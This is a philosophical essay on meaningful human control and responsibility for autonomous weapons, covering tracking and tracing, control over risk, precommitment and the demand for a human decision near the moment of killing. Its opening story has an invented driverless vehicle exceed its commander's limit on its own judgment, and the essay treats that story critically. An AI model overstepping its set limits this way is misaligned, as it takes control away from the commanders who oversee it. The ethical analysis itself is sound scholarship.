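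The more favourable ratings rest largely on a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through because it is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, since the purpose of the mission is to save the soldier's life. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

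A good lieutenant would probably have done the same. Hepworth and colleagues invented the vehicle, including its good judgment, so the story illustrates what following a commander's intent would involve for a machine but is not evidence that an existing machine can do it. They also observe that research on shared understanding between people and robots has measured only the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". The "yes" for shared understanding therefore seems premature.

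The story is also about a rescue. When the vehicle exceeds a limit, it takes a longer road, but a weapon that exceeded a limit might attack outside the square, where the commander may have troops of her own. She would be wise to let a weapon use initiative only to decline an attack her order permitted, never to make one it ruled out. The lieutenant's decision to wait beside the barn is initiative of this safer kind.

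Hepworth and colleagues stress that mission command requires communication. Some of it can happen before launch. In their story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, who could have corrected a misreading. The commander of the six-hour weapon could arrange a similar check at six, but nobody will be able to answer a question from it at eleven.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the strongest reply to the objection that something else carries out the commander's plan. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. A person is responsible only if the process that leads her to act lets her recognise and respond to strong reasons, which a phobia can prevent. The process must also be her own, not one that somebody instilled by brainwashing.

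Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond the person's mind to the devices she uses to act. If the weapon is part of the mechanism by which the commander makes and carries out decisions, it matters much less that she was elsewhere when it attacked. They explicitly deny that a person must be close to the effect in space or time to control it. A distant planner can have control if the whole system, including the weapon, responds to the relevant human reasons and a suitable person is responsible for what it does.

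Their tracking condition concerns the first of these demands and draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It depends on what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. Their example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It performed well by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. A weapon could likewise do well in trials by detecting something that only happened to accompany its targets.

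If the howitzer had been outside the square, the commander's weapon would not have attacked it, so the weapon tracks her reasons for setting the boundary. If the vehicle had been a combine harvester, good recognition software would have ruled it out. But the weapon would have attacked the howitzer whether or not a family was in the barn, so it doesn't track her reason for sparing them. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) treats the two conditions as criteria for how much control people have. This seems sensible here, since the commander has considerable control over where the attack takes place but very little over who dies in it.

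In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that robots could not yet meet the tracking condition if they attacked without supervision in unstructured surroundings. For example, a robot would have to distinguish ordinary civilians from civilians who seemed to have joined an armed resistance. Better recognition software could change this, and they allow that future weapons might meet the condition. People can also make the condition easier to meet by changing the surroundings, as when separate lanes keep driverless cars away from cyclists. A commander usually can't rebuild a battlefield, but she can sometimes choose to use a weapon only in simpler places, such as the open sea.

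Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and launches it anyway, because she wants the military advantage and doesn't care about the civilians. On their account, the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are. A more decent commander who launched the same weapon over the same barn would have less control over it, because she would also want it to spare the civilians and it is too crude to do that reliably. This may seem odd, but it is easier to accept if we remember that control is not the same as permissibility.

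Veluwenkamp, in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues instead that the system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an act whether or not anyone is moved by them. The family's presence is a reason not to attack even if the commander doesn't care, so on his view she would lack meaningful control as well. But he points out that this makes it harder to identify who is responsible. According to many versions of consequentialism, the same reasons apply to everybody, so if a weapon tracked those reasons, its behaviour would not show whose they were. MacIntosh's good robot could be such a machine, behaving excellently without its conduct reflecting any particular person's control.

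Baum and colleagues reply that a person has the relevant reasons because of her roles. In their civilian example, the head of a research group has reasons to make time for her students because she supervises them. The same reply seems to apply to the commander, who has duties towards the people near her targets because she ordered the attacks. A weapon that responded to those duties would be responding to her reasons.

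For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold her to account for it. Finding somebody to blame afterwards is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though no one means to misuse it.

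This is a lot to ask of a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon. The list includes its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately, which they could not in the six-hour case. Tracking and tracing may also conflict. A weapon that could respond to families and surrendering crews would probably be more complicated than one that only recognised vehicles, so a commander might find it harder to understand what it would do.

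### Distant and immediate intentions

To decide which reasons a machine should track, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio adapt Bratman's distinction between intentions for the present and intentions for later, which they call proximal and distal. A driver's intention to brake now is proximal, and her plan to get home safely is distal. They place reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences the system's behaviour. Distal reasons usually come earlier and are more complex, and a society's laws and values are even more distal than an individual's plans.

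A delay between an intention and the machine's response does not change how the scale orders intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The vehicle responds about fourteen minutes later, but the intention to steer away is still immediate in their sense, because it concerns that particular movement. The commander never had such an intention about the howitzer. She intended to protect the town and, presumably, to avoid killing the people who live in the square. This supports the view that the length of the delay is not the main difference between her weapon and a bullet.

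A person can be in control while having only distant intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that train passengers plan to reach a place by a certain time without intending any particular speed or route. But they can rely on a driver to brake if somebody is on the line. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also warn against treating people as in control when they hold "very loose reins", meaning that processes they don't really understand or control carry out their general plans.

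They illustrate the problem with a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it could not respond adequately to his intention to arrive safely. Besides failing to detect the lorry, it had no way to recognise that he was not ready to take over, so it could not respond by slowing down and pulling in to the side. The commander's weapon has no driver who could brake, so any control she has at eleven must come from its response to her distant intentions.

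The weapon would therefore need to respond to her reasons for setting the parameters as well as to the parameters. It would have to hold its fire if there was a family in the barn or the crew was trying to surrender, and perhaps if the guns no longer threatened the town. Better sensors and software might make some of this possible. But if the two sides agreed a ceasefire at ten in a distant capital, there might be no sign of it in the square, and then neither a weapon with better sensors nor a lieutenant whose radio had failed could detect it.

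## Which outcomes the commander controls

The commander of the six-hour weapon chose a type of vehicle and left the rest to the weapon and to events. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued in the 2000s that when such a weapon attacks the wrong people, there may be nobody to hold responsible. People are responsible only for what they control, and on this view no human controls what the weapon attacks. The weapon can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent. A human pilot who attacked the same people would normally have been responsible, so the machine seems to leave a "responsibility gap".

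Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, grants that responsibility requires control, but argues that the commander does control the risk that the weapon will do harm.

### An order that makes the difference

Himmelreich calls his definition "robust tracking control". A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
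- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An order can be anything that sets the weapon its task, including parameters typed into a computer. Under the definition, making an outcome more likely isn't enough to control it. A woman who buys 99 of the 100 tickets in a raffle will probably win, but she doesn't control whether she wins, because in some similar situations the other ticket wins. A general who orders the tide to come in fails the second condition, because the tide would have come in anyway.

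Himmelreich's definition of control requires only that the outcome follow the order. Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, it can be met by a weapon that isn't sensitive to moral reasons. Himmelreich chose this definition partly because he thinks it is harder for a commander to meet. If she has control even by this standard, people who believe in a responsibility gap can't object that the standard is too lenient.

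In the case Himmelreich calls Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain enemy compound at a specific time, and it does so. She controls this outcome, as she would control a slow missile's attack on a chosen bridge. Himmelreich assumes that the weapon is reliable and that no other commander is in charge of the same region. The second condition would fail if a neighbouring commander might have bombed the compound anyway. The first would fail if we counted the one launch in a thousand when the engine cuts out as a relevantly similar situation, and hardly anyone would then control anything. The definition therefore has to ignore rare failures, but it doesn't specify how rare they must be.

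In Command 2, the order is to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and nobody stays in contact with the weapon. It finds a target that it must attack immediately or not at all, and attacks it. The target turns out to be legitimate, but the commander doesn't control whether the weapon attacks it, because in similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to attack something else, or nothing. The same is true of the six-hour weapon, whose commander would have had no more control over the attack on the howitzer if the barn had been empty.

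Himmelreich calls "the weapon attacks this target" a particular outcome and "the weapon attacks some target or none" a probabilistic outcome. An attack on this target is one way the probabilistic outcome can come about. He holds that the commander controls the probabilistic outcome. If she gives the order, the weapon might attack some targets, and if she doesn't, it will attack none.

A weapon that is never deployed also attacks "some target or none". Himmelreich excludes this case by making deployment part of the outcome. But then the outcome occurs whenever the weapon is launched, whatever it does afterwards, so controlling the outcome amounts to controlling the launch. Matthias and Sparrow can accept that somebody decides to launch. For Himmelreich's answer to show more than that, the outcome has to include how likely the weapon is to do various things, as his talk of risk suggests.

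### What the commander intends

The commander intended the weapon to attack whatever met certain conditions, not the particular howitzer beside the barn. In *Conditional Intentions*, Ferrero (2009) examines intentions of this form. He writes about what people intend to do themselves, but much of his account also applies to what the commander intends to do with a weapon.

"The statue will dine with Don Giovanni if invited" can mean that the statue will form an intention to dine once it is invited, or that it already intends to dine with him if he asks. In the second case, the condition is part of what the statue intends. The commander's intention must be of the second kind, because she may be asleep at eleven and forms no new intention when a howitzer appears.

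Ferrero also distinguishes enabling conditions, which make an action possible, from restrictive conditions, which limit when the person means to do it. Donna Elvira vows to tear out Don Giovanni's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. Finding him is an enabling condition, because she can't attack him until she does. His failure to return is a restrictive condition, because she means to spare him if he comes back, even if she could kill him. Detection is likewise an enabling condition, because the weapon can't attack a gun until it detects it. Location inside the square is a restrictive condition, because the weapon could destroy a gun that it detected 200 metres outside, but the commander doesn't intend that.

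If no gun enters the square all morning, Ferrero's account implies that by noon the commander has neither succeeded nor failed in her intention to have the guns attacked. The intention becomes moot, though she might be pleased that the town was safe. A logician might instead regard "attack any gun that enters" as satisfied. Ferrero objects that a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive does not seem to carry out her intention by killing him tonight. He admits that her professional duties could explain what is wrong with this, so he relies more on the idea that carrying out an intention is an achievement, and nobody achieves anything merely because a condition can no longer be met.

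Someone with an intention of this kind has to prepare before its condition is met. Masetto intends to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée. He hopes it won't happen, but he still has to be ready. Before launch, the commander must likewise keep her own guns out of the square and find out whether the weapon can recognise the enemy's.

Ferrero thinks most intentions also have conditions that people don't state. The commander presumably intended the weapon to attack guns unless a family was sheltering a few metres away, even if she never put it that way. If she had gone to the barn herself, she would have followed this unstated condition. The weapon applies only the conditions that somebody has built into it, so its attack on the howitzer met all of them but violated the commander's condition about families nearby.

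If the weapon mistook a combine harvester for a gun, the attack would not meet the conditions the commander stated. She would not have intended it, but she might still have controlled how likely it was.

### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich's main case concerns surrendering soldiers. A commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It wrongly identifies a column of enemy soldiers as legitimate targets, although they have shown that they want to surrender, and bombs them. He observes that three claims about the commander can't all be true:

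1. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these soldiers.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Fischer and Ravizza use a weaker notion of control, on which the first claim is false. Some who reject the second believe that people can be responsible for outcomes that are a matter of luck. On their view, a driver who looks at his phone and kills a child is responsible for the death, even if another driver who is just as careless kills nobody. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier act that the person did control, and still others think it depends on whether what happened reflects the person's judgments and attitudes.

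Himmelreich rejects the third claim. He agrees that the commander is responsible, but thinks she is responsible for taking a risk, not for this particular bombing. To make this more plausible, he describes a case called Random Killing. A killer has two victims and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He turns it on, and the first victim dies. The killer controlled whether one of them would die, but not which, and it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich thinks that the killer's control over whether one of them would die is part of what makes him responsible, and that it entitles us to treat him much as we would if he had chosen the first victim.

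But the killer's machine always kills somebody, whereas the drone might return without attacking anyone. The killer therefore controls whether there is a death, while the commander controls only whether there is a chance of one. The killer also intends to kill, but the commander doesn't intend to kill surrendering soldiers.

Himmelreich addresses the difference in intention with another case, Failed Rescue. An injured climber will die unless somebody reaches him. The head of a mountain rescue team orders an attempt that everybody knows is risky. It fails, and the climber and one of the rangers die. Although she hoped both would live, she has to answer for her order by explaining why the risk was worth taking. She may even have to apologise to the ranger's family. Whether anyone should blame her is a separate question that depends partly on the evidence she had and on whether she was reckless.

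This account convincingly describes what we would ask the head of the team, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose two commanders launch identical drones with equal care, and only one drone bombs surrendering soldiers. On Himmelreich's view, both commanders are responsible for the same thing, because they took the same risk. That seems fair to the unlucky commander. But only she has anyone to apologise to, and she would be apologising to the soldiers' families for the deaths, which is hard to explain if she is responsible only for the risk.

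The dispute over the third claim is about responsibility. Himmelreich concedes the first claim, that the commander does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers.

### Twelve harvesters

An example with invented figures shows what control over a risk involves. Suppose two combine harvesters cross the commander's square every hour, and the weapon has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a self-propelled gun and attacking it.

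Twelve harvesters cross in six hours, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 12 × 0.01, or 0.12. If she ordered a hundred such missions, the weapon would attack about twelve harvesters. The chance that all twelve get across safely on one mission is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 89 per cent, which leaves an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack. If she let the weapon operate for 72 hours, 144 harvesters would cross. The expected number of wrongful attacks would rise to 1.44, and the chance of at least one to 76 per cent.

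| Order | Harvesters crossing | Chance of an attack on each | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 12 | 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 72 hours | 144 | 1% | 1.44 | 76% |
| Six quieter hours | 3 | 1% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Six hours, with a second sensor that must agree | 12 | 0.2% | 0.024 | 2% |

The commander decides the duration outright. She can also affect how many harvesters cross by choosing the place and time of day, although the farmers ultimately decide. Wood (2026), who argues that people can keep meaningful control of weapons they no longer supervise, describes a similar problem. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from heavy farm or construction machinery. The people deploying it could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely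 to be out but the tanks may still be there. They would need to know local habits, because farmers may harvest late into the night in a dry summer.

The chance of an attack on each harvester depends mainly on the engineers. But Wood expects that commanders will often be able to require several sensors to agree, or to raise the confidence the software must reach before attacking. They might also load a list of markings so that the weapon never attacks anything bearing them. Stricter settings usually mean that the weapon misses more of its real targets. On soft ground a tank may cause hardly any vibration, so a weapon set to attack only when it detects vibration might never attack a tank. If the guns in the square are shelling a town, missing one could also lead to civilian deaths.

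The calculation leaves out the commander's limit of four attacks, which would barely change the six-hour figures. It also assumes that the mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the software normally recognises harvesters, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the light that morning will make it misread all twelve. Each harvester still faces a 1 per cent chance of attack, and the chance of any mistake on the mission falls from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. If the software does misread them, however, the weapon could attack all twelve without the limit, which stops it after four attacks. The number of attacks she allows therefore has little effect on the chance of a mistake, but a low limit can greatly reduce the harm in the worst case.

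Himmelreich's definition can apply to the risk itself. The risk that the weapon will attack a harvester is zero if the commander orders nothing, 11 per cent if she orders six hours, and 76 per cent if she orders 72. Choosing among these levels gives her much more control than choosing only whether to launch. She still doesn't control which harvester the weapon attacks, or whether it attacks any on the day.

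### Whether this is too cheap

Someone who releases a tiger in a town square also controls a risk, in a thin sense. If he opens the cage, the tiger may or may not maul people, and if he leaves it shut, it will maul nobody. He therefore meets Himmelreich's definition of control for this outcome, just as the commander does for hers, but few people would say he has the tiger under control.

Wood accepts something close to this for guns. A man who fires blindly into the air does not control where the bullets land, but Wood insists that the man still has meaningful control over his weapon and is using it with gross negligence. Otherwise, Wood argues, we would have to conclude that a shooter loses control whenever wind moves the bullet. This doesn't follow, because a marksman can estimate the wind and correct for it, whereas the man firing into the air has not tried to direct his bullets at anything.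 We can say that this man lacks control over where his bullets go without saying the same of the marksman.

Elsewhere Wood says that the person who deploys the weapon must be competent as well as have the power to release it. She must be able to reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to set limits that would narrow the possibilities. Wood calls a machine used in this way "will-extending". He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to an officer who has stopped thinking about whether to accept them. Wood thinks this officer may not meaningfully control anything, even though he approves every strike. A commander who has carefully set a weapon's limits can have more control than that officer, even if she is asleep when it attacks.

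Competence is a better test than mere release, and the harvester figures suggest how to apply it. Unlike the man with the tiger, who can only open the cage or leave it shut, the commander can choose between many orders. If she knows roughly how each one changes the risk, she can choose an order for its effect on the risk. An officer who launched the same weapon on its factory settings without having read the test results could have controlled the risk too, but in practice he would be closer to the man with the tiger.

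Wood also argues that nobody fully controls outcomes, only the actions and processes that they set in motion. A soldier under fire from a building may throw a grenade into it, knowing that civilians may be inside. He controls the grenade even if it kills them. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands certainty about outcomes. But the soldier has chosen the building, and the grenade explodes within seconds, so he has left far less undecided than the commander. Wood thinks that people probably need to take more precautions as the distance and time between releasing a weapon and hitting the target increase.

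### When nobody knows the odds

The commander in the example knows that each harvester has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked. If she believed this but the true figure were 10 per cent, her six-hour order would carry a 72 per cent chance of at least one wrongful attack. She would still decide how long to expose the farmers, but she would greatly underestimate the danger.

Himmelreich considers the objection that commanders may not be able to foresee what these weapons will do. He replies that no soldier or machine recognises legitimate targets perfectly, so any commander can foresee that mistakes might happen. He adds that armed forces will test the weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. The first point is true but doesn't help much, because a commander can know that mistakes happen without knowing whether they happen once in ten times or once in a hundred. The second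 is more useful, provided the test conditions resemble those in the square.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard are much less confident that a weapon's behaviour can be predicted. It depends on how the weapon's software interacts with its surroundings and with an enemy who may be trying to deceive it, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. Some weapons may also adapt after launch. Software that is working correctly may therefore produce an attack that nobody foresaw, without anyone having been negligent. Taddeo and Blanchard think it would be unfair to hold a commander morally responsible for such an attack merely because of her rank, when she neither intended it nor had the information to foresee it.

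Their solution is for the commander to accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "moral gambit". She learns what the weapon can do and where it may fail, and does everything possible to limit the harm. She then decides to use it, hoping that nothing unforeseen will happen but accepting moral blame if something does. Nobody can order her to take the gambit, and it doesn't come automatically with her post. The people who design and develop the weapon must accept responsibility in the same way.

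Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. If the weapon is lethal, the commander is gambling with other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame doesn't make that acceptable. Civilians are immune from attack, so she may not use a weapon against people if she can't predict whom it will select. Taddeo and Blanchard think enemy soldiers can object too. Soldiers may give up their right not to be killed, but only on the understanding that their enemies will kill them intentionally and within the rules of war. That understanding doesn't cover being killed by a machine that does something nobody intended.

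The complaint seems weaker for soldiers than for civilians. Artillery shells also miss and kill soldiers nobody aimed at, and we don't usually think this wrongs them. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter. Their objection would then be mainly to risks of unknown size, and it would weaken as testing improved.

They distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons by the purpose of their use. They count destroying equipment as non-lethal, but also require a high level of assurance that the weapon is unlikely to kill anyone. The commander of the six-hour weapon might claim that she only wanted to destroy guns, but she could hardly give that assurance about howitzers with crews inside.

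The gambit makes it clear who will answer for the attack. It gives the commander no more control, except what she gains by learning about the weapon and limiting the harm it could do. Refusing responsibility would not have changed whether she could prevent an attack on a harvester.

Miller (2025) draws a milder conclusion from unpredictability, even for weapons that learn. In his view, unpredictability reduces control but does not necessarily remove it, so the question is whether enough control remains. The answer depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, which its users can reduce by preventing it from learning during a mission. It also depends on the weapon's firepower and range, the quality of its data, how close civilians are, and what is at stake. Miller has in mind a drone with a small payload that flies a few kilometres over trenches in an area civilians left long ago. A country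 fighting for its survival, as Ukraine arguably is, might have reason to accept more unpredictability than others.

Most of these factors affect the danger, and commanders can often influence them. The stakes, however, affect whether it is right to use the weapon, not how much control anyone has over it.

Miller argues that political leaders and commanders are responsible for the unjust harm a weapon does if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. No one needs to volunteer for this responsibility, and designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share it. Wood (2024) puts more weight on the decision to deploy, arguing that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for "deployment decisions and everything following from those".

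Wood's rule goes further than Himmelreich, who denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Since Wood also says that people control their tools, not the outcomes, he seems to give up the claim that responsibility for an outcome requires control over it. Like Devitt's meaningful human command, his rule makes clear who is accountable but leaves the question of control open.

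Miller tolerates unpredictability, but he would prohibit the six-hour weapon because nobody can override it after launch. He argues that a human must be able to intervene because only human beings can understand moral principles and act on them as such. He finds it very difficult to see why anyone would leave out an override they could include, but an obvious reason is that jamming can block the signal an override depends on.

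An override is also not always useful. Miller allows that it could be right to use an automatic defence against a single attacker who threatens to kill a great many civilians, even when other civilians are nearby and the operator has no time to make an informed judgment about overriding it. The override might make little difference to the risk in that case, but it could make a large difference over six hours. If a commander heard at ten that families were moving into the barns, she would have an hour to think before the weapon found the howitzer, and with a working radio link she could call the weapon back.

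## Binding oneself not to reconsider

The commander had no radio link because she expected jamming. Suppose instead that a link would work, but she leaves it off because she doesn't trust what she, or the enemy, might do with it. She would be giving up the power to call the weapon back in order to get a better result. This is precommitment, and people sometimes have good reasons for it.

### Ulysses and the mast

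In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him, however much he begs, until they have passed the island.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his view, a fully rational man would not have needed the rope. But Ulysses knew that he was weak, and he used that knowledge to achieve indirectly what a rational man could have achieved directly. Elster set five conditions for binding oneself:

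1. A person carries out one decision now to make it more likely that she will carry out another decision later.
2. If the first decision changes her later options, it does not merely add new ones to those she already had.
3. The first decision sets up a causal process in the outside world.
4. She feels less resistance to the first decision than she would have felt to the second if she had not bound herself.
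5. She binds herself by doing something, not by failing to do something.

The third condition rules out mere resolve. A smoker who promises himself to stop has changed nothing outside his own head, but one who goes on a long mountain walk without cigarettes has made it impossible to smoke. The first condition rules out accidents, such as forgetting the cigarettes at home.

The first condition also distinguishes between two commanders who can't recall a weapon after launch. One has no link only because of jamming. Her loss of the power of recall is a side effect of using the weapon, so she has not bound herself in Elster's sense. The other refuses a working link so that she can't interfere later. She is much closer to Ulysses, but still an unusual case, because Elster describes someone who makes her own later decision more likely, and this commander has no later decision to make.

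She does seem to meet the fourth condition. It is easier to order an attack on a type of vehicle at six than to approve an attack beside an occupied barn at eleven. That difference makes the early order an effective way of binding herself. It is also a reason to be wary of the order, because her resistance at eleven might be justified.

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, distinguishes the reasons for precommitment from the devices people use. Someone may want to protect herself against a passion, for example, or a change in her preferences. She can do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping herself from knowing about it. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral. Caesar burned the letters so that he would have no occasion to be angry with the men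 who wrote them.

A commander who omits the communications link uses two of these devices at once. She can't recall the weapon, and she can't learn anything from it that would make her want to. Unlike Caesar's ignorance, which protected the people he might have harmed, hers could leave a family in danger.

*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) explains why Ulysses governs himself when he has his crew tie him up. He is calm when he gives the order and expects to lose his judgment later, so he has reason to side with his earlier decision and disown the later one. The crew carry out exact instructions, including when to untie him. Kis argues that if Ulysses had left them to decide whether and when to release him, he would have surrendered the exercise of his autonomy.

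But the crew receive two sets of orders from the same man. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how they know which Ulysses to trust. Part of the answer must be that the goddess Circe warned him about the Sirens before he sailed, so he knew what would affect his judgment and roughly where. Without some such knowledge, the fact that a person gave one order earlier is no reason to prefer it.

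The answer is also less clear when someone expects her preferences to change but expects to remain rational. Suppose a woman wants an early night but knows that her friends will persuade her to stay out, so she asks her brother to drag her home at ten. She may be protecting a sensible plan from a passing mood, or spoiling an evening she would have been right to enjoy.

### The demand for a human decision close to the killing

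Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must decide close to the moment when the weapon kills, even if the commander wants to bind herself. According to MacIntosh, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued in 2014 that this moment is the last chance to reconsider. If no human decides then, people have arguably abdicated moral and legal responsibility for the killing. MacIntosh compares the moment to the final telephone call to a governor who can still stop an execution.

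*Banning Autonomous Weapons* (O'Connell, 2023) gives two main reasons for the demand. The first is that nobody can predict what learning software will do, and it may override the limits that people set before launch. A programmer might specify members of Islamic State as targets, and the weapon might then "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because much of the data about the two groups would look alike. This is a serious objection to weapons that keep learning after launch. It is weaker against the six-hour weapon if its makers fixed its software in advance, though even fixed software can misread what it detects.

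Her other reason would still apply even if engineers solved the problem of prediction. She holds that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to take a life is made. A machine can only imitate compassion. She accepts that a human may decide badly, but maintains that even a psychologically impaired person's decision would respect the victim's dignity more than any mechanised killing could.

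O'Connell endorses four conditions for human control that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed. The person in control must:

- be fully aware of the context and situation of a specific attack;
- be able to perceive unexpected changes in the circumstances;
- keep the power to suspend or abort the attack;
- have time to deliberate about its significance.

O'Connell acknowledges that these conditions amount to a ban on autonomous weapons. At six in the morning the commander has plenty of time to deliberate, but there is no specific attack yet for her to be aware of. By eleven there is a specific attack, but she cannot see or stop it.

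Peter Asaro, again in MacIntosh's account, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the law of war must respect public morality even where no treaty states it. He thinks the public expects people to keep meaningful control of weapons, so lawmakers should explicitly require this. He also suspects that human dignity requires a human, not a robot, to bring about any killing. The first argument depends on what the public expects, and many people who dislike the idea of a robot hunting soldiers might accept one that shoots down missiles.

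Interpreted strictly, O'Connell's demand for the power to abort would also rule out artillery shells, since they can't be aborted once fired. If she exempts shells because they land before much can change, she has to allow some decisions made in advance.

### When thinking again might make things worse

MacIntosh replies by dividing the demand into three questions: whether anybody should revisit the decision when a weapon is about to kill, whether anybody should reverse it, and, if so, whether a human or a machine should do this. He assumes that the person who launches the weapon has morally acceptable goals, uses the best information available, and considers the laws of war. She chooses the option with the highest moral expected utility, weighting how good or bad each possible outcome would be by how likely it is. He then describes cases in which such a person would do better not to reconsider.

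In the first kind of case, the commander expects to be best informed and to see the moral issues most clearly when she launches. At six, she has her staff, her maps and perhaps a legal adviser with her. By eleven, she may be under fire and getting contradictory messages, including false reports of families sheltering in the area, spread by the enemy to make her call off the attack. If she can expect this, she has reason to stick to the earlier decision.

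This reason for keeping to a plan is close to Ferrero's and has the same limit. The commander may well think more clearly at six about how much risk the town justifies. But she can't know at six whether anybody will be in the barn at eleven, because the family hasn't arrived yet, and being calm doesn't make up for missing that fact.

MacIntosh's second kind of case concerns long-term effects. His example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, assuming the old account that the bombs would save more lives than they took. He notes that historians have disputed this account and does not claim it is true. If it were true, someone horrified by the immediate prospect should still not have radioed the planes to turn back.

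But this argument applies to reversing a decision more than to revisiting it. If the long-term benefits outweigh the immediate deaths, a person who thinks again and reasons well will reach the same conclusion and let the planes go on. She needs to prevent herself from thinking again only if she expects the nearness of the deaths to distort her reasoning. In that case she foresees a lapse, as Ulysses did, and needs evidence that it will be a lapse.

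A third, practical argument is that a link that lets the commander recall the weapon might also let an enemy hack the weapon and use it for evil. If the mission is worth carrying out without such a link, MacIntosh sees no reason to make it worse by adding one.

Whether he is right depends on the size of the risks, as some invented figures show. Suppose the weapon has a 10 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack during its six hours unless the commander calls it back, and that with a link she would find out and call it back in half of those cases. The link would then prevent a wrongful attack on 5 missions in 100. Suppose also that an enemy who took over the weapon would do ten times as much harm as one wrongful attack. The link would then be worth having only if the chance of a takeover were below 0.5 per cent.

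The figures would change if the link could carry only an order to stop. An enemy who broke into it could save his guns but could not redirect the weapon against the town or the commander's own troops. This could still do harm, because the guns might go on shelling people, but probably much less than ten times the harm of a wrongful attack. The threat of hacking is therefore a better argument against full remote control than against recall.

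MacIntosh also considers how reconsidering affects the people who have to do it. He imagines several drone operators who each launch an autonomous drone at the same target, like the members of a firing squad. If they could follow their drones and recall them, each might pull back on discovering that his drone was likely to be the one that killed. The job might then go undone, or the last operator to notice might be left with the guilt. In another case, someone who personally carries out a necessary killing suffers lasting trauma, or becomes more willing to kill wrongly in the future. MacIntosh thinks it would be better to spare her this by having a machine do the killing.

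These drawbacks are real, but they can't justify an attack that ought not to happen. If the operators pull back because they see that the target is a wedding party, their reluctance is useful. MacIntosh assumes that the killing is necessary, and one purpose of reconsidering is to check whether it still is.

He has a separate answer to the claim about dignity. Even if death by robot is bad in some way, it doesn't follow that nobody should ever inflict it. Pain is bad, but a person should still grab a hot doorknob if she must to escape a fire. He also thinks that a victim might sometimes prefer to be killed by a machine, because a human killer could show pity and chooses not to. O'Connell would probably reply that this possibility of pity is the reason for having a human there. They disagree about what people owe to those they kill, and settling that would not show whether the commander controls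 her weapon.

### Compassion, learning and new facts

MacIntosh distinguishes two ways a person might come to regret a launch. In the first, compassion tempts her to call the weapon off, as she knew from the start it would. He thinks she shouldn't reconsider on that ground, because she has already taken the temptation into account. In the second, she discovers that far more people will die than she predicted, which does give her grounds to reconsider.

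The philosopher Martha Nussbaum suggests a possibility between these. As MacIntosh presents her view, people can also learn about morality when they act on a decision. Someone may plan to kill a man because she thinks justice requires it, then find that she can't face doing it and conclude that mercy would be better. She now thinks any death is worse than she had supposed, though she doesn't expect more people to die. If she leaves the killing to a machine, she loses the chance to learn this before the man is killed.

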